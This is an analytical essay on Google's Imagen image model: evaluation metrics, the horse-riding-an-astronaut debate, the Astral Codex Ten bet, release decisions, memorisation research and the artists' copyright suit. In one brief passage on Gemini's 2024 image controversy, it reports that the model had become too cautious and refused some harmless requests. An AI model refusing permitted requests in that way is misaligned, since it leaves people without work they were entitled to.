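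*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human ratings of four models' pictures for 1,000 COCO captions. CogView2 had the best FID, but people ranked it third for realism. A small public version of GLIDE, which people ranked second, had the worst FID, ten points behind CogView2. If a ten-point gap can favour the less realistic model, Imagen's three-point lead over DALL-E 2 is weak evidence of greater realism, and the DrawBench raters' preference is better evidence.

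Other researchers found technical faults in FID. *TRIG* (2026) cites work showing that resizing or compressing pictures changes their FID, and that the score's bias differs from model to model. According to studies cited in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), FID also underrates diffusion models on pictures of faces. That matters less when comparing Imagen, DALL-E 2 and GLIDE, since all three are diffusion models.

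Otani and colleagues also found weak agreement among raters on DrawBench. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their raters scored 0.13 for realism and 0.19 for alignment, compared with 0.41 and 0.48 on COCO. Google's raters may have agreed more, because they chose between two sets of pictures, which is easier than scoring single pictures from 1 to 5, as Otani and colleagues' raters did. Nobody outside Google can tell, because the Imagen paper, like the other 36 in Otani and colleagues' survey, did not report its raters' agreement.

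Two more of their results bear on the DrawBench contest. It took over 100 prompts to rank the four models consistently, and a DrawBench category has fewer than 20 on average, so the count of 7 out of 11 could easily have come out differently. Lightly screened workers also gave Stable Diffusion 3.81 out of 5 for realism, while the most carefully selected group gave it 2.65 and agreed with one another far more, so careless raters apparently overrate generated pictures. Both models' pictures on DrawBench were generated, so Google's decision to keep all its raters probably blurred the difference between the models more than it favoured Imagen.

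Several groups have tried to fix FID. CMMD, for example, uses features from CLIP instead of Inception and a different distance measure. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) proposes a version of FID that takes the prompt into account. On one collection of human preferences, a combination of FID and CLIP score ranked models with only 30% accuracy, worse than either score alone.

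To compare models, though, researchers largely moved on to other tests. GenEval became popular but then grew less useful for telling models apart. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) notes that GenEval scores rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. GenEval's automatic checker also makes mistakes. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 pictures that GenEval had marked wrong and judged 190 of them correct. Public "arenas", where users vote between two pictures, give a current ranking but don't show what a model gets wrong.

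Newer tests measure more than literal accuracy. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts such as a beach ball and a marble in a swimming pool, where the model has to infer that only the ball floats. GenOlympiad has 801 prompts chosen for difficulty, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Google's Nano Banana Pro, the best image model tested, fully satisfied 23.9% of them. DrawBench is now used mainly as a source of examples. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026), for example, still illustrates its results with "A horse riding an astronaut."

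### A horse riding an astronaut

An astronaut riding a horse had become the best-known demonstration of DALL-E 2, and Imagen drew it well too. But when the prompt was "a horse riding an astronaut", all four Imagen pictures that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus examined were wrong. Soon after Imagen's announcement, Marcus argued in *Horse rides astronaut* that a system with a deep understanding of language would not make this mistake.

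He reports several replies. The AI researcher Joscha Bach joked that Imagen might have had the wrong training set. Luca Ambrogioni, a machine-learning professor, suggested that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the request. Gašper Beguš of Berkeley wondered whether the model had learned which arrangements of things are usual in the world. Someone else blamed the captions in the training data.

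Then Behnam Neyshabur (2022), a scientist at Google, posted two successful pictures after changing the prompt to "A horse riding on back of an astronaut" and "A horse riding on shoulders of an astronaut". The second wording worked almost every time. He thought the first worked less well because people often use "on back of" for riding a horse. He wrote that the need for rewording was "not ideal" but that critics should acknowledge the progress.

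Marcus thought Imagen's ability to draw the scene refuted all the earlier explanations, because it ruled out both a limit in the image model and a gap in the training pictures. He concluded that the fault lay in the connection between words and images. He also doubted the original success, suggesting that Imagen may have drawn an astronaut on a horse by recognising the two nouns and putting them in their usual arrangement, which he compared to keyword matching.

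He was right that Imagen did not reliably understand the plain sentence, since a person who understood it would not need the hint about shoulders. But the rewording doesn't rule out Beguš's explanation. Imagen combines the prompt with what it has learned about pictures in general. If riders in its training pictures are nearly always people, swapping two nouns may be too weak a signal to override that pattern, while "on shoulders of" is strong enough. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) describes a similar effect in DALL-E 3, where reversed prompts such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger" were more likely to come out right with the style set to "vivid" than to "natural". The successful rewording also doesn't show that Imagen followed the grammar, because the word "shoulders" would help even a system that only matched keywords.

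Marcus admitted that his evidence was limited because Google had not let him try the system. He also had a result from a Berkeley laboratory, which had asked Imagen for a red cone on a grey cube on a blue cylinder, with a green cube nearby. Imagen left out the grey cube and put the cone on a blue cube. Marcus further argued that Imagen has no step that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, so he saw no reason to expect its images to reflect that structure. Later work weakens this last argument. Spingarn and colleagues found that diffusion transformers, which also lack such a step, can usually distinguish "a white box on a black box" from its reverse.

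### The bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better language models to solve most of these problems. A commenter called Vitor thought instead that truly solving them was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100. On June 1, 2025, they would give the best available image model five prompts, with ten tries at each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disputes.

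Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had obtained Imagen's pictures for the five prompts with Google's permission. Imagen would not depict people, so he replaced the people in the prompts with robots. He judged that Imagen succeeded on three of the five prompts, Google's Parti model on two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion on none.

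Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its raters to check the Imagen pictures. Only the cat was a clear success, with nine raters approving the best picture. They split five to five on the llama because the supposed bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached to the tail. Nobody thought the robot in the last prompt looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

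Surge AI also ran a rare outside comparison of Imagen and DALL-E 2, with 20 raters who did not know which model had made each picture. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two, and one of Imagen's wins depended on whether the robot or the cat was supposed to wear the hat. Five prompts are too few to prove much, but the result is more consistent with the mixed alignment scores on DrawBench than with claims of a breakthrough.

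In January 2024, Edwin Chen of Surge AI, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, found that newer models still fell short. By Alexander's own count, Google's Imagen 3 reached three out of five that December, though Chen's team did not confirm it. The bet ended on June 1, 2025 with pictures from ChatGPT's 4o model, which got all five right at the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the full history:

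| Prompt | Imagen, 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (Surge AI) | DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in the raven's mouth | no | no | no | yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | yes | split | no | yes |
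| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick | no | no | no | yes |
| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | yes | no | yes | yes |

Alexander took the result as support for his view that "real understanding" is pattern-matching that goes deep enough. He also published a test in which 4o still made mistakes when asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once.

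In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but denied that five successes amount to mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He then asked 4o for five new characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed all four times. He offered Alexander a new bet that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

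Contamination is a fair worry, but it can't explain everything. Marcus reports that 4o got one of his own prompts right, a nightclub scene with a scientist holding a blue frisbee that has a red basketball resting on it. The mistakes he lists from his first stage picture also differ from Imagen's. The person had too many arms, the bear too few heads and the bicycle only one wheel, but he mentions no error about who was carrying what.

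Alexander can reasonably conclude that three years of ordinary development fixed failures that Vitor expected to last far longer. But OpenAI has disclosed too little about how 4o differs from DALL-E 2 for him to conclude that scale alone fixed them, as he suggested in 2022. Marcus can conclude that success on a few famous prompts doesn't reliably predict success on new ones. His stronger suggestion, that these systems work by something like keyword matching, has become harder to defend.

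Image models took longer to draw a horse riding an astronaut than to meet the terms of the bet. In June 2025, Marcus's *Image generation* reported that Google's Imagen 4 had failed the original prompt in all four attempts. In another of his tests, described in *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Google's Gemini succeeded only after several rounds of prompting. In April 2026, Willison (2026) shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle, made from a prompt that described the whole stack in plain words. By then the horse and astronaut were famous enough to have reached the training data, though the full stack was probably new.

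Rewording prompts still helps, as it did for Neyshabur, and a language model can now do it. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the GenOlympiad prompts, the share that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 fully satisfied rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Most of the gain came on prompts that require a calculation, such as the dice, and on those that call for written text. The share rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on calculation prompts but fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial ones.

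## Why Google withheld Imagen, and what it released later

Marcus could not try the horse-and-astronaut prompt himself because Google had released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. In the paper's closing section, Saharia and colleagues said they withheld them because of what people might do with the model and what it had learned from its training data.

### The paper's reasons

The team first mentions the risks of harassment and misinformation, citing a law-review article on deepfakes. They don't report trying to misuse Imagen themselves, so the paper has no evidence on how easily someone could have faked a news photograph, for example. Raters found Imagen's images of people less realistic than its images of other subjects, so convincing fakes of people may have been harder to make than the sample pictures suggest.

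The next concern is that datasets collected from the web include pictures of people who never consented to this use and mostly don't know about it. Emily Denton, a member of the Imagen team, co-wrote one of the critiques that Saharia and colleagues cite on this point. But withholding the model does little for these people, because Google had already copied their pictures and trained on them. It protects them mainly if the model can reproduce those pictures, and researchers tested whether it could the following year.

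The paper is most specific about LAION-400M. Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe audited the dataset in 2021 and found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's team wrote that this finding informed their judgement that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time". They had filtered part of their training data for pornography and toxic language. The project page contrasts that part with LAION-400M, which suggests that they didn't filter LAION-400M in the same way. They could have done so, at least roughly, because each entry includes an estimate of how likely the image is to be unsafe for work.

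In December 2023 LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, withdrew its datasets after the discovery of child sexual abuse material in them, according to the *Complaint* (2024) that four artists filed against Google. The discovery supports the team's caution about releasing a model trained on such data, but also raises the question of why they used the dataset at all.

The team also found social biases in Imagen's pictures. The model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Pictures of activities, events and objects showed cultural biases too, even without people in them. The text encoder, T5, may have contributed, since it learned from web text that has biases of its own. The paper bases the bias findings on "small scale internal assessments" but gives no numbers and doesn't describe the methods, so readers can't tell how strong the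 biases were or whether DALL-E 2's were weaker.

Few methods for measuring bias in image generators existed at the time. The team suggested adapting one from image-labelling models, normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two labels occur together than chance would predict:

$$\text{nPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares of pictures with each label, and $p(x,y)$ is the share with both. The result is 0 if the labels are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 generated pictures of people at work, 100 show nurses, 500 show women and 90 show female nurses. If the labels were unrelated, we would expect 50 pictures of female nurses, so the score is ln(0.09/0.05)/−ln(0.09), or about 0.24. A table of such scores would have let others check the claim about professions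 and see whether later versions improved.

Two further reasons are about quality as much as harm. One is Imagen's weakness at generating people. Poor pictures of people are a reason to delay a product, but they would be an ethical problem mainly if some groups came out worse than others, and the paper doesn't report a test of that. The other is that generative models can drop modes, meaning they leave out some of the less common kinds of image in their training data. A group that is already rare in the data may become rarer still in the output. Strong guidance could make this worse, since it reduces variety.

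Google Research wrote on the project page that it would not release Imagen "without further safeguards in place", which left room for a later release. The team also promised in the paper to explore a framework for "responsible externalization" that would weigh the value of outside auditing against the risks of open access.

### Who was allowed to test it

The lack of outside access soon became a public dispute. In September 2022, after Alexander announced that Imagen had won his bet, Marcus (2022) complained in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that he had repeatedly asked Google to give scientists access and received no reply. Tristan Thrush had waited almost four months for an answer to a similar offer. Thrush had led the work on Winoground, a test with 1,600 items in which a model has to match two images to two captions made of the same words in a different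 order. One pair is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People score about 90% on it, while the models Thrush's team tested did little better than chance.

Marcus accused Google of giving exclusive access to a friendly writer instead. He guessed that Google had tried Winoground privately and failed, but offered no evidence beyond Google's silence. He also doesn't mention that testing Imagen on Winoground would have required adapting it, because it generates images and doesn't match them to captions. One way would have been to check which caption helped it denoise a given image better.

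Alexander replied that Google had not misled him and had played no part in planning the test. He had been "begging for someone" to run his prompts, and a reader who worked at Google got permission and ran them exactly as written. Alexander never used the model himself. He added that accusing Google of deception would make it less willing to help amateurs in future.

His account answers the charge of deception, but Marcus still has a point about unequal treatment. If an employee could safely run a blogger's five prompts, an employee could also have run a published test for Thrush and sent back only the results. Nobody outside Google would have needed access to Imagen, so the risk of misuse can't explain why Google didn't do this. Google may have lacked staff time or wanted to avoid a bad score, but it gave no reason.

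### What happened when rivals released theirs

Google could have given outsiders partial access to Imagen rather than withholding it or publishing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper by Irene Solaiman, then policy director at the AI company Hugging Face, describes six levels of access: fully closed systems, staged release, hosted demos, paid programming interfaces, downloadable models and fully open models. A closed system gives its developer the most control, but it also concentrates power and shuts out independent researchers. Opening the system allows far more scrutiny but can't be undone. Imagen was at the closed end in May 2022, and Google's two main rivals soon tried other levels.

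OpenAI began admitting people to DALL-E 2 from a waiting list in April 2022 and opened it to everyone in late September. It ran the model on its own servers, so it could block prompts, suspend users and change the system as problems came up. In July it announced a change to make pictures of people more diverse when the prompt specified neither race nor gender, and said that early users' reports of biased images had helped it develop and evaluate the change. Google's team had found a similar bias in Imagen and could have learned from the same kind of feedback.

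In August 2022 Stability AI and its partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, so anyone could download the model, run it at home and switch off its safety filter. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported finding nearly 3,000 AI-generated images of abuse on a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download what they needed and make the pictures offline, where no company would notice.

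Open weights also have clear benefits. Much of the later research on text encoders, including the experiments on Flux and Stable Diffusion 3, depended on models that outsiders could download and examine, which nobody outside Google could do with Imagen.

Open weights also made it easier to study memorisation, a model's tendency to store particular training images. In early 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues at Google and other institutions published *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They prompted a model many times with the caption of a training image, looked for outputs nearly identical to one another, and compared those with the original. They recovered about a hundred images from Stable Diffusion, mostly ones that appeared many times in the training data.

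Carlini's team could also test Imagen, since several of them worked at Google. They chose 500 training images that were unlike most of the others, and Imagen reproduced three, although each appeared only once in the data. The same approach recovered nothing from Stable Diffusion in 10,000 attempts. Three in 500 is a small share, and the researchers had picked likely candidates and already had the captions. Still, the result makes the consent argument stronger than it was in 2022, because a public Imagen could have exposed pictures of people who had never agreed to be in its training data.

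Keeping Imagen private therefore avoided a real privacy risk. It did much less to limit misuse in general, because anyone could use Stable Diffusion three months later. Google couldn't have known this would happen in May 2022, but it knew OpenAI had begun a staged release. A similar release of Imagen would have let outsiders look for problems while keeping the weights private.

### Google's own releases

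Google soon began to release Imagen in stages, but did not open the research model to scientists. The artists' complaint gives the dates up to Imagen 2. The video software maker invideo lists the dates of Imagen 3's release and Imagen 4's announcement. Fortin and Odoom (2025) announced the last stage in *Announcing Imagen 4 Fast and the general availability of the Imagen 4 family*.

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
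|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Imagen in the AI Test Kitchen app | A selected group, "in a very limited form" |
| May 2023 | Imagen on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI | Business customers |
| October 2023 | Imagen models in Google Search | People who had opted in to an experiment |
| December 2023 | Imagen 2 | Google's customers |
| August 2024 | Imagen 3 | At first approved Vertex AI users, and from December all of them |
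| May 2025 | Imagen 4 | Vertex AI users |
| August 2025 | Imagen 4, general release | Developers using the Gemini API |

The first of these releases, six months after the paper, was only partly the reversal that the complaint describes. It was a small trial to collect feedback, which is close to what the paper had proposed, and Google had only said that it would wait for safeguards before releasing the model. The products shared the Imagen name but may have been trained on different data from the 2022 model. Google disclosed less about its training data as time went on. For Imagen 2, it wrote that it had "invested in training data safety" and added guardrails against violent, offensive and sexual content, but it didn't list the datasets, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had dealt with the problem that the paper had stressed most.

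Bias became a public problem again in February 2024, when Google's Gemini app, which used Imagen 2 for images, showed people of varied ethnicity where that was historically inaccurate, including as German soldiers of the Second World War. Google paused the app's images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Images of people returned with Imagen 3 that August.

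The 2022 team was right to worry about pictures of people, but its finding of a bias towards lighter skin was too general to guide a correction. A system that shows more variety for "a nurse" may score well on average and still fail on a prompt that names a time and place. Google needed to test these two kinds of prompt separately, and the small checks in the paper were not enough.

Google eventually replaced the Imagen line with Gemini's Nano Banana models. It first set the shutdown for June 24, 2026, according to an earlier version of its guide *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")*. In June, Google announced that the three main Imagen 4 models would shut down on August 17, almost exactly a year after their general release to developers. The guide's current version has all Imagen models across the company shutting down "as early as" that date. By the autumn, the documentation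 menu beside Google's *Release notes* listed Nano Banana for image generation but not Imagen, which suggests, but doesn't directly confirm, that the shutdown went ahead.

According to the migration guide, Imagen also had a setting that controlled whether it would draw people. The Gemini models have no such setting and draw people by default. Watermarks were optional for developers using Imagen, but every Gemini picture carries SynthID, Google's mark for identifying AI-generated images.

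### The artists' lawsuit

The 2022 paper's openness about its training data led to a lawsuit. On April 26, 2024, the photographer Jingna Zhang and the cartoonists Sarah Andersen, Hope Larson and Jessica Fink sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California. They asked to represent all artists in the same position.

Their *Complaint* depends on the paper's statement that Google trained Imagen on LAION-400M. The artists searched for their names on two websites that index the LAION datasets and found their work there. LAION-400M contains web addresses and captions but no image files, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures. The artists conclude that Google must have copied theirs. They also argue that Imagen's weights are themselves an infringing work derived from the images. This claim is more ambitious because it treats the trained model as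 a kind of copy.

The case against Imagen 2 is weaker. The artists allege that Google used LAION-400M again and kept quiet about it to avoid a lawsuit. They offer no direct evidence, but cite the dataset's use in the earlier model and Google's March 2022 hiring of Romain Beaumont, one of the dataset's creators.

In November 2024 the court combined the suit with another against Google, according to *GOOGLE LLC AND ALPHABET INC. ACCUSED OF COPYRIGHT INFRINGEMENT*, a case summary by the artists' lawyers at Joseph Saveri Law Firm. On September 11, 2025, Judge Eumi Lee allowed the infringement claims over Imagen and five language models or chatbots, including Gemini, to proceed. The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that she dismissed the claims over ten other models with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't simply refile them. She also dismissed all claims against Alphabet, according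 to Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025).

Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit* quotes the judge's reasoning that the plaintiffs had alleged no facts about the ten models and had not claimed that their works were in the training data. Her ruling did not decide whether Google had infringed any copyrights, but it gives AI companies a reason to disclose less about their training data. Google named a dataset for Imagen, and the artists could build a case on it. A company that names none is harder to sue, but also harder to audit, and the Imagen paper had called for thorough documentation of datasets.

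At a four-hour hearing on February 20, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Judge Lee to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of copyright owners. Google's lawyer, David Kramer, argued that the court could not identify the works involved because Google kept no list of the works used to train Gemini. He also said Google's terms of service already allowed it to use material people had uploaded. Judge Lee said the wording of those terms had "set me on my heels", as Courthouse News' *Authors, illustrators push for copyright owner class in case against Google AI* (2026) reports.

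The first objection is weaker for the original Imagen than for Gemini, since LAION-400M is a list of web addresses. But the list doesn't show who owns each picture or whether Google has a licence for it. Kramer pointed out that Andersen had uploaded illustrations to Google and that Larson didn't own the copyright in the cover of one of her books. If every artist's claim needs such checks, a class action becomes hard to run. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) also described the licences as a possible obstacle.

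Judge Lee made no ruling at the hearing. The day before, she had paused the exchange of evidence until she decided on the classes, ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports. She had still not decided by October 19, 2026, when both sides opposed a request by seven textbook authors to join the case and lead their own group. Google called the request "too little, too late". The artists' and authors' lawyers suggested that the court either deny it for now or wait until 60 days after the class decision. PayAuthors reports that the hearing on the request is scheduled for January 6, 2027.
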